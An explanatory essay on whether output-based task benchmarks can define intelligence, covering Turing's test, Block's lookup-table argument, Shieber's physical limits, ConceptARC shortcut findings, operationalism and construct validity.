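# Can intelligence be specified through task benchmarks?

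## What is an output-based definition of intelligence?

An output-based definition of intelligence counts a system as intelligent if it does certain things well. The system might be a person, a crow or a computer program. The only evidence that matters is how it responds to what it receives, such as the answer it gives to a question or the move it makes in a chess position. The definition ignores the system's *mechanism*, which is the internal process that produces the response. Other definitions consider some of the mechanism too, for instance by requiring consciousness or a likeness to the human brain.

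No definition of either kind has won general acceptance. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about seventy. Output-based definitions particularly appeal to researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who need to know whether one machine is better than another and usually find out by comparing their scores on tasks. People now rely heavily on these scores when arguing about how close AI has come to human intelligence, so it matters whether a set of tasks can specify what intelligence is.

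### From Turing to the black box

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that looking for the meaning of the words in common usage would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, and in most retellings, the contest is between a machine and a person.

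Typed messages keep looks and voice out of the contest while letting the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's examples include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. These figures were part of his forecast rather than the test's standard, which was comparison with human players. Language models have since passed some versions of the test.

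A machine might think very differently from a person and so play Turing's imitation game badly. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success in the game is therefore evidence of intelligence, but we can conclude very little from failure, which is why John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the test one-sided.

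McCarthy (2007) defines intelligence far more broadly in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. But he held that intelligence also involves mechanisms. He complained that chess programs substitute large amounts of computation for understanding, and he compared competitive computer chess to geneticists breeding fruit flies to win races.

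His definition also needs to say what a goal is. Rich Sutton, a machine learning researcher, asked in a short essay whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal (Matuschak summarises the essay in *Rich Sutton*). He answered that a system has a goal when an observer finds it more useful to understand the system through its outcomes than through its workings. That seems reasonable, but it means that whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer.

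In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) tried to combine the precision of Turing's single, detailed task with the breadth of McCarthy's definition, which covered every goal without describing any. They borrow black-box testing from software engineering, where a tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without seeing the code. They argue that definitions drawn from humans and animals are as poorly suited to machines as a zoologist's definition of swimming is to submarines. They share Turing's aim but think he was wrong to assume that great skill in conversation implies intelligence.

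Their account of skill is worth having, because it turns "does well" into something countable. For every input, rank the possible outputs by how close each would bring the system to its goal. A system is skilled if it picks from the top of the ranking often enough. At chess that means choosing a move likely to lead to victory more than x per cent of the time, where x is whatever the tester decides. Intelligence, on their view, takes knowledge, reasoning and learning as well. They combine these in a formula, which in simplified notation runs:

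$$I = \alpha K + \frac{\beta P}{\gamma t} + \delta\,\Delta K + \varepsilon\,\Delta P - \zeta\,\Delta t$$

Here K is how well the system's internal model of the world matches the real one, P is how close its chosen actions bring that model to the desired state, and t is the time the system takes to choose those actions. Each Δ is the change in a quantity with new experience. The other Greek letters are weights, and whoever applies the formula chooses them.

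I don't think a black-box tester could use this as it stands.

K and P both describe a model inside the system, which the tester cannot see, and Sritriratanarak and Garcia concede that they have not shown how to measure the terms. A system that knows a great deal but learns slowly can also score above or below a quick learner, depending on how the weights α and δ compare.

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo asks for less and gets further. A useful notion of intelligence, argues Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, should not favour one species, one origin (evolved or built) or one kind of mechanism. It should stay close to the way scientists already use the word, and it should do some work that "cognition" and "rationality" do not. Those demands lead to a description purely in terms of behaviour. An intelligent system is one whose behaviour is, often enough:

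- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in the light of past experience.

Coelho Mollo deliberately leaves "often enough" vague. A system does not count as intelligent if it succeeds only by luck or can only recognise objects in pictures. Borderline cases are left to judgement, based on whether calling the system intelligent helps to explain anything. Because this is a working description rather than a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, Coelho Mollo is untroubled by the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every sensible reply in a giant table.

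### Why leave the mechanism out?

Researchers define intelligence by outputs mostly because outputs are what people can test. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) is a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It points out that scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. What the machine can do is much easier to measure, and matters more for its effects on the world. Developers also often keep the inner workings of new systems to themselves, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, so an outsider may have little except outputs to go on.

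An output-based definition also lets researchers apply one standard to people, animals and machines without first deciding which of them have the right internal workings. It avoids disputes about inner life, too. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, taken to its extreme, this view means the only way to be sure that something thinks is to be that thing, which rules out certainty about other people as well as machines. In practice people assume that others think, and an examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions about it. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought the question of whether machines can think could be answered without solving that mystery first.

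### What the definitions leave open

"Does certain things well" leaves open which things, how well, with what resources and compared with whom. Judgments about chess programs depend on how people fill in these details. Coelho Mollo holds that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, makes rational choices but isn't intelligent, since it does only one kind of thing. Sritriratanarak and Garcia count a chess engine's skill as partial intelligence. McCarthy was willing to call programs that do impressively on well-understood tasks "somewhat intelligent". More chess games wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much breadth intelligence requires, not how well the programs play.

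A test that scores only a system's output can miss the time and money used to produce it. Burnell and colleagues compare a system that fixes a programming bug in one minute with another that takes six hours. A test that checks only the final code would rate them equal. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, the expense varies with the amount of text they process and the software built around them. According to work surveyed in *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), existing evaluations fail to account for this.

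Whether a machine counts as generally intelligent can depend on the standard chosen. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines already exist. A reader can accept every fact they cite about the machines and still question which standards are reasonable.

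### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues made one of the most careful attempts to specify such a definition. They reviewed nine existing definitions of AGI, including Turing's test, and derived six principles. The first is to focus on capabilities rather than processes. Another is to separate performance, which is how well a system does a task, from generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. For example, a pocket calculator does arithmetic superbly but has almost no generality, whereas an early chatbot would discuss any topic but often did so badly.

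Their framework, "Levels of AGI", grades performance against people and then classes each system as narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early language program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
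| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and competing general systems at level 1 and placed no general system higher. Those ratings should not be used to judge current systems.

The percentiles largely, but not completely, specify how well a system must perform and compared with whom. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people fluent in English. The comparison group may be a few hundred specialists for a rare skill or most of the population for a common one, so "Competent" can mark very different degrees of difficulty from one task to the next. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI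 definitions, rates the framework highly for making generality explicit but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open which tasks a system must be able to do. They limit the tasks to non-physical ones, ask for tasks that people value in real life, and insist that some involve learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. But they do not list the tasks or fix the share that a system must pass. Their definition of Competent AGI requires median performance on "most" cognitive tasks, yet when they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent. A system that reached the median on 700 of 1,000 tasks would meet the definition but probably fall short of the share they expect a test to require.

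They have good reason to hold back, since nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. They therefore propose a living benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system's failure at tasks people can typically do would count against its rating, while a long run of passes would support the rating "for practical purposes". But someone has to choose the new tasks, and the 2026 audit points out that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its tests.

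Later work has filled in parts of the scheme. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces the split between narrow and general with graded levels, the highest of which is success across most human cognitive domains. Using these levels still requires a list of domains. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose ten broad mental abilities with tests for each. Like Morris and colleagues, they look at what a system accomplishes, regardless of its method.

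### How "does well" becomes a score

In one of Turing's sample questions, the interrogator types "Add 34957 to 70764", and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621.

This becomes a *task* once it has a situation (the typed request), a goal (the correct total) and a rule for scoring how well the player met the goal. The correct total is 105721, so the answer is wrong by one digit, and its score depends on the rule. It gets 0 if the rule requires an exact match, five sixths if each correct digit earns credit, and full marks if any answer within 1 per cent counts as correct. With a ten-second time limit, it would fail whatever its digits. In the imitation game the error might even help, since Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to pass for a person.

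A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Suppose a benchmark consists of a hundred such sums, marked by exact match, and a system gets 92 right. Its accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tasks, is 0.92. Whether that is a good score depends on whom the system is compared with. If the median bookkeeper scores 97 and the median member of the public 85, the system does worse than the typical bookkeeper but better than the typical member of the public.

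The score also depends on the *harness*, the software around a model during a test, which determines the model's inputs, memory and tools. A harness that includes a calculator might raise a score from 92 to 100 with no change to the model. Burnell and colleagues accept this consequence but admit that it is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system because that is what people will use, and they want human participants to have the same tools.

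Arithmetic alone is a poor measure of intelligence, so testers use a *battery*, a collection of different tests whose results they report together or combine. Suppose the same system scores 92 on arithmetic, 80 on a reading test and 20 on chess problems. Its average is 64. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a stricter rule and scores each family of abilities by the worst result among its batteries. Applying the same rule to these three tests gives a score of 20.

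People usually care about those hundred sums only as evidence of a *construct*, an attribute such as numerical reasoning that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from results. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that attribute. Burnell and colleagues warn that the inference can fail when the tasks do not isolate the ability, or when the system's training data included test material. A system that had memorised the hundred totals would score 100 but might be unable to add a new pair of numbers.

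## What is lost when mechanism is set aside?

A tester can easily catch a system that has memorised a hundred sums by asking it a new one. That would not work on the imaginary lookup machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which has a stored reply to everything a tester could say. Block held that such a machine would have no intelligence at all. If he is right, good outputs are never enough to make something intelligent, however many tasks a definition of intelligence covers.

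### The lookup table

Block began by making the output-based definition as strong as he could. Turing's test relies on a human judge, and human judges fall for simple tricks. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father" and answering with stock phrases, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted that someone could define a "sensible" reply purely in terms of behaviour. Conversational intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person or a clever person pretending to be stupid still has this capacity.

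There are finitely many words, so a person could type only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers could go through these strings and store in a machine those that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, and the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence.

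Ned Block imagined a machine that replies sensibly to anything for an hour by matching what it is told to stored conversations and copying out the reply. It meets a definition of intelligence based only on behaviour, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

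Psychologism allows an intelligent system to work differently from a human. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have very different minds. He thought that denying their intelligence would be crude chauvinism. He excluded only processing as simple as the table's, and admitted that he could say little about the "richness" such processing lacks. The argument also applies beyond conversation. If a robot's senses can deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time, programmers could in principle write a table for everything it does.

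One objection is that Block has just changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answered with the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player looks like a genius until we learn the method, so performance can mislead us about intelligence even in the ordinary sense of the word. That seems right, but the example is weaker than the table, because a game against a single grandmaster would expose the player, while no question asked within the hour the table covers would expose the table.

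### Could the table be intelligent?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks people dismiss the table too quickly. The lookup routine is obviously stupid, but *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) focuses on the table's contents. Suppose cognitive science one day produces a program that models a human mind. Programmers often speed up software by computing results in advance and storing them. An automatic process of this kind, carried far enough, could turn the model into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to write them. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, nobody can rule out that the table is intelligent too, only with a shorter lifespan.

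Block also points out that the table would have to store a time for every character as well as the words, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

This reply is weak because it treats the table as intelligent on the basis of how it was made. Block also considered a table that came into existence by cosmic accident, whose outputs could be identical to those of McDermott's table. Anyone who says that only McDermott's table is intelligent accepts that outputs do not settle the question. The alternative is to say that both tables are intelligent because intelligence is just having the right pattern of replies. That position is consistent, but few people would find it easy to believe that a table produced by accident is intelligent.

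### Would the table fit in the universe?

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000 choices for each word of a conversation. The number of possible exchanges of 20 words is therefore:

$$10{,}000^{20} = (10^4)^{20} = 10^{80}$$

That is roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each further word multiplies it by 10,000. Most of these exchanges are gibberish, but an interrogator can type gibberish and the machine must be able to answer it. Even a count restricted to meaningful sentences is enormous. Block assumed 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations.

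The programmers can save some space by storing a branching tree instead of a list of whole conversations, because the machine needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types 10 of the 20 words, the tree has 10<sup>40</sup> branches, but it reaches 10<sup>80</sup> once the interrogator has typed 20 words.

None of this troubled Block, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and for that the machine only has to be conceivable. According to McDermott, the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot replied that Turing needed his claim to be true only in the actual world. People who use benchmarks are in much the same position, because they want to know about systems that somebody could build.

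In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber grants that an unintelligent lookup table could conceivably pass the Turing test. But he argues that if a real system passed, that would be overwhelming evidence that it was not using one.

His argument starts with sampling. Suppose that a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks, and that a judge picks *k* sequences at random. The chance that the system responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than:

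$$e^{-k/16}$$

The probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. A judge who sees enough good replies can therefore conclude, with a tiny chance of error, that the system would also have replied well to many remarks that nobody made.

A table that stored replies to a fixed share of all possible remarks would become too large for the universe to hold, because its size grows exponentially with the length of the test. A table of replies to only the remarks actually made grows in proportion to that length. Shieber's most generous estimate is that the universe could hold 10<sup>200</sup> bits, and he cites work in physics that gives 10<sup>120</sup> or 10<sup>90</sup>. A table for 10<sup>80</sup> exchanges would fit within any of these limits, so a test of 20 words is not quite long enough to rule one out. At about five bits of information per word of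 English, the table exceeds even the largest limit after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. If that limit were too low by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, a test of about 800 words would still be long enough.

Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), takes account of the speed of light. A table the size of the universe is useless if the reply takes billions of years to arrive. With this restriction, the longest test a table could pass lasts about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in every cubic centimetre, could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

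I find this convincing against the pure table, but it does not rule out many other mechanisms, and Shieber says he has not shown the test to be sufficient for intelligence. Block suggested combining a smaller set of stored replies with tricks like ELIZA's, and the calculation does not cover such a hybrid. Shieber also gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. The program is very compact, so a judge could rule it out only by knowing that the system was working alone.

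### What a benchmark has to add

Physical limits don't prevent a lookup table from passing an ordinary benchmark, because a table for a fixed set of tasks needs only one entry per task. A benchmark of a hundred sums, for example, needs a table with a hundred entries.

Suppose the tester announces instead that any two five-digit numbers may come up. There are 8.1 billion possible pairs, and a table of their totals would take about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. With twenty-digit numbers there are about 8 × 10<sup>39</sup> pairs. At a terabit per cubic centimetre, that table would be about 500 times the volume of the Earth, while a few lines of code could still add the numbers. Even if the tester asks just a hundred questions in each case, the twenty-digit test is much harder to pass by memory because the tester could have asked so many more questions.

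An output-based definition therefore has to refer to tasks that might have been set, as well as those that were. It is still output-based, because it concerns only how the system would respond. But the tester has to choose the tasks unpredictably and keep them secret. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the person asking the questions sticks to topics the program can handle. The transcript may impress an outsider, but it isn't evidence that the program is intelligent.

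A time limit is also output-based, since anyone can time a reply without examining how the system works. Sritriratanarak and Garcia require planning to happen "in a timely manner" because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by trying every possibility. Time limits are much less effective against lookup tables, which are fast, and both researchers accept that a table could have perfect skill at a task with no other intelligence.

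Limits on size target lookup tables. Dowe and Hájek, whose proposal McDermott describes, would require a program to be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. This rule is not output-based, since two systems can give the same outputs and differ in size. Block made this point when he argued that anyone who amends the definition to exclude exponential growth already accepts that internal processing matters. He is right, but the concession is small, because measuring a computer's storage takes no theory of how it thinks. A tester can often avoid measuring storage at all, because Shieber's argument turns a limit on size into a minimum length for the test. Doubling the storage adds only one bit to that length, or about a fifth of a word.

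Testers can also limit preparation, for example by excluding systems that have practised on the test's own tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and measures intelligence by how little experience a system needs to become good at something new. Both approaches depend on a system's history as well as its present and future outputs, since two systems may respond identically from now on even if only one saw the answers beforehand. If there are good records of what went into a system, testers don't have to examine its mechanism.

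### Right answers from wrong rules

Unlike Block's tables, current AI models answer many questions they have never seen. The practical worry is that a model may reach the right answer by a rule that will fail later. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles covering 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

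In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2025 for the rule as well as the finished grid. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and could run Python code. The human results came from an earlier study in which people saw pictures. The researchers judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or incorrect.

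| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | about 19% |
| Humans | 73% | about 7% |

o3 did slightly better than people when scored only on whether the grids were correct. But in one puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, Claude's rule was to find the digits that appeared least often and return the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer. The digits were arbitrary labels for colours, so the rule could have failed on the same puzzle with different labels.

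The gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the human rules behind correct answers, and nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw digits. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category in only about 55 per cent of cases.

A stated rule is an output, so this experiment did not observe mechanism directly. The rules matched the models' grids more than 90 per cent of the time, which makes them reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, but a model could still state one rule and use another that gives the same grid. Asking for the rule also revealed abilities that the score did not reflect. When o3 was given pictures instead of text, it got only 29.2 per cent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for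 40.0 per cent of the puzzles.

A solver's answer reveals a wrong rule only when that rule and the right one give different answers for the test grid. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs the rules behind wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. In one puzzle, the solver has to arrange four copies of a pattern in a square, turning each copy a further 90 degrees. Some solvers reflected the copies instead, and others did not turn them. Both mistakes are obvious when the pattern is lopsided, but both wrong rules give the correct answer when the pattern looks the same however it is turned or reflected.

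More test grids help expose shortcuts, provided the grids are varied enough. A shortcut that fails on one in ten possible grids has a 73 per cent chance of passing three random grids and a 35 per cent chance of passing ten. But some shortcuts work on every grid in the set. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape by finding the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. Beger and colleagues note that this works on all of that puzzle's test grids. It would fail on a new grid with a sparse shape on top.

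A different rule might also give the same answer as the intended one on every possible grid. Gemini decided what was inside a shape partly by checking whether the neighbouring background connected to the edge of the grid. For a closed outline, a region of background is outside exactly when it connects to the edge, so a rule based on that check could always be right. Under an output-based definition, such a rule counts as equal to the intended one, which seems right to me if the only goal is solving these puzzles.

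Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17 per cent. In about 70 per cent of puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong, so the result of a one-grid test would have depended on which grid was chosen. They tested only models whose weights are public, so these figures do not describe the strongest systems. A model can also find the right rule and make a mistake when applying it, so not every failure means it found the wrong rule.

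The number of examples matters as well. Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller model, VARC, on three examples of each puzzle, and it fully solved 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it fully solved 58.3 per cent, which fits their suggestion that it had learned partial rules or shortcuts from three.

They also examined the internal states of Qwen3.5-27B, which grouped the puzzles more by the operation required, such as recolouring or moving an object, than by the concept each puzzle was meant to test. They have not yet shown that the model uses this grouping to produce its answers.

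## Can intelligence be whatever the tests measure?

Beger and colleagues could call a model's rule "unintended" because they knew which concept each puzzle was meant to test. But researchers have no agreed concept of intelligence to check their tests against. One response is to define intelligence as whatever the tests measure. This is an *operational definition*, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it.

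### Bridgman and Boring

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke, so he needed new ways to measure the pressures he had reached. He had also learned from Einstein that "at the same time" has no fixed meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to check it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

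Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they find the distance to the moon by timing light there and back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he held that the two methods strictly define two concepts, which should have different names. He allowed a single name for convenience, as long as the methods agreed wherever people could use both.

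Four years earlier, the psychologist Edwin Boring had said much the same about intelligence. He had helped to test recruits for the US Army during the First World War, and the public was worried by the army's finding that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Boring wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test." People who took a test twice got similar scores, a different test ranked them in roughly the same order, and scores stopped rising at about age fourteen. In his view, the "mental age" finding meant no more than that. Adults presumably keep gaining skill and knowledge, and some competent army surgeons had scored badly.

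People usually quote the slogan without the rest of the article. Boring called his definition narrow and wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word. He meant the definition to serve only until further observation allowed them to extend it. He suggested they do this by giving a large group an intelligence test and some other measure, and seeing whether the scores rose and fell together. He would not count a rat's success in a maze as intelligence until someone had shown such a correlation.

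### Why the slogan fails as a definition

Under a strict operational definition, each test defines its own concept. OpenAI's o3 did far better on the ConceptARC puzzles as text than as pictures, and by Bridgman's rule the two scores measure different abilities that need separate names. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, though it aims to describe nature with only a few. The problem is especially awkward when people compare humans with machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that we expect "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we are comparing two people or two AI agents. If we use a different test for each comparison, the word has two meanings.

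A strict operational definition also makes every test infallible. Suppose a misprinted answer key gives marks for wrong answers. If intelligence is whatever this test measures, the top scorers are the most intelligent and there is no error to correct. But scientists talk about error and replace their instruments with more accurate ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, realists about measurement use this practice as an argument. They take accuracy to be closeness to a true value, which makes no sense if the value is whatever the instrument shows.

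The definition also doesn't explain why anyone chose these tests. In *The Reliability Of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of sporting experts who must devise tests of athletic ability. The tests must take no more than an hour and measure the true capacity of all men anywhere, for their whole careers. The committee needs some idea of what athletic ability is before it chooses between a sprint and a golf swing. Bridgman himself admitted late in life that he had never really explained what makes an operation suitable.

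*On Defining the Intelligence of Behaviour and Machines* (Millar, 1971) argues that testing machines on "intellectual tasks" does little to avoid the problem of defining intelligence, because someone still has to decide which tasks are intellectual. If they choose tasks that seem intellectual to humans, the choice is subjective and centred on one species. If they choose tasks that require intelligence, they rely on the notion they wanted to avoid. Morris and colleagues face the same difficulty when they define Competent AGI by "cognitive" tasks.

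Millar preferred to rate the part of a machine that selects and controls its tasks. That requires examining the machine's mechanism, so it can't be part of a definition based on outputs. But the circularity argument still holds, and it applies to any list of tasks. People who choose tests of intelligence start with some notion of what intelligence is, though they need not end with the same one.

### Tests that can count against each other

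In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network* rather than from a single procedure. This network is a set of predicted relations among the construct, other constructs and things people can observe.

For example, a network might predict that people who reason well also have good working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, and that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A psychologist writes a new reasoning test and gives it, along with some established tests, to a thousand people. If the new scores correlate with the older reasoning tests and with memory, but not with emotional intelligence, the test has support. If they correlate mainly with reading speed, the test probably measures reading speed. Psychologists would discover the muddled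 answer key in the same way, because the people it favoured would do badly on the other reasoning tests.

Boring partly anticipated Cronbach and Meehl's scheme by using correlations to decide what else involved intelligence. In their scheme, the correlations can also be evidence against the original test.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should work this way. At present they often start by building a benchmark and say that it tests "reasoning" or even "morality". Freiesleben would have them start with the network:

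1. Set out the predicted relations. Freiesleben borrows a standard theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, solving a syllogism and planning.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task. An item might ask for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The items should represent the task, the models should not have trained on them, and separate benchmarks of the same task should give similar results. If someone will use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, the scores should predict how well it does that.
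3. Combine the task scores into a weighted average for reasoning, and check across many models whether it correlates with other abilities as predicted.
4. Where it doesn't, revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process.

This approach has two main rivals. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the attribute really exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, because researchers have traced the mechanisms behind narrow abilities such as addition but not behind anything as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, ask instead whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Their question is sensible, but answering it does little to explain what reasoning is. Networks also suit an output-based definition,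 because testers can check every relation in a network using scores alone.

The fourth step is the hard part. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human network would not predict. Either the benchmarks are bad or the network is wrong for machines, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature.

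Freiesleben may underrate a drawback of changing the network. Starting with a human theory was meant to make "reasoning" mean what ordinary readers think it means, and each revision to suit language models takes the word further from that meaning. Eventually a model's reasoning score could be valid and still mislead most of the people who read it.

Borsboom also objects that psychologists' networks contain too few relations to define their terms precisely. Freiesleben replies that giving the same people dozens of tests is difficult, whereas running another benchmark on the same models is easy. This is true, but many models share training data or descend from one another, so a hundred models may supply much less evidence than a hundred people.

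Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that even a well-supported network would not show whether a model keeps its ability when a company builds it into a legal research tool, or whether lawyers would catch the tool's mistakes.

### How temperature became measurable

Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because intelligence tests produce numbers, they are easy to mistake for something like a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length, whether in soldiers or in bricks. But they had to learn to isolate temperature too, and the philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they did it.

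Early investigators of temperature began with the feeling of hot and cold, then built thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands as it warms. A thermoscope has no numerical scale and shows only which of two things is hotter. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with their senses, and they could then use it to correct those senses. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. A thermoscope shows that the water in the bowl has one temperature throughout. Chang calls this relation the "principle of respect", according to NYU's lecture notes on his book *Inventing Temperature*. A new standard must agree well enough with the old one, but it can correct the old one in particular cases.

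Instrument makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on the scale. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standard. Proposed fixed points included melting butter, blood heat and the temperature of the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

Boiling water became the usual upper fixed point for thermometers, although the temperature at which it boils varies. Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the air and found that the water then boiled at about 112°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish recommended using the steam instead, whose temperature was much steadier. About a century later, John Aitken's experiments showed that even the steam point depends on dust in the air. Thermometers had still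 worked because ordinary air contains enough dust.

Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers calibrated at the same two fixed points can still disagree in between. According to the notes from NYU, De Luc checked mercury by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his 0-to-80 scale, the mixture should have read 40, and the mercury stood at 38.6. But the expected reading of 40 assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. The physicist Ernst Mach later argued that until people choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly.

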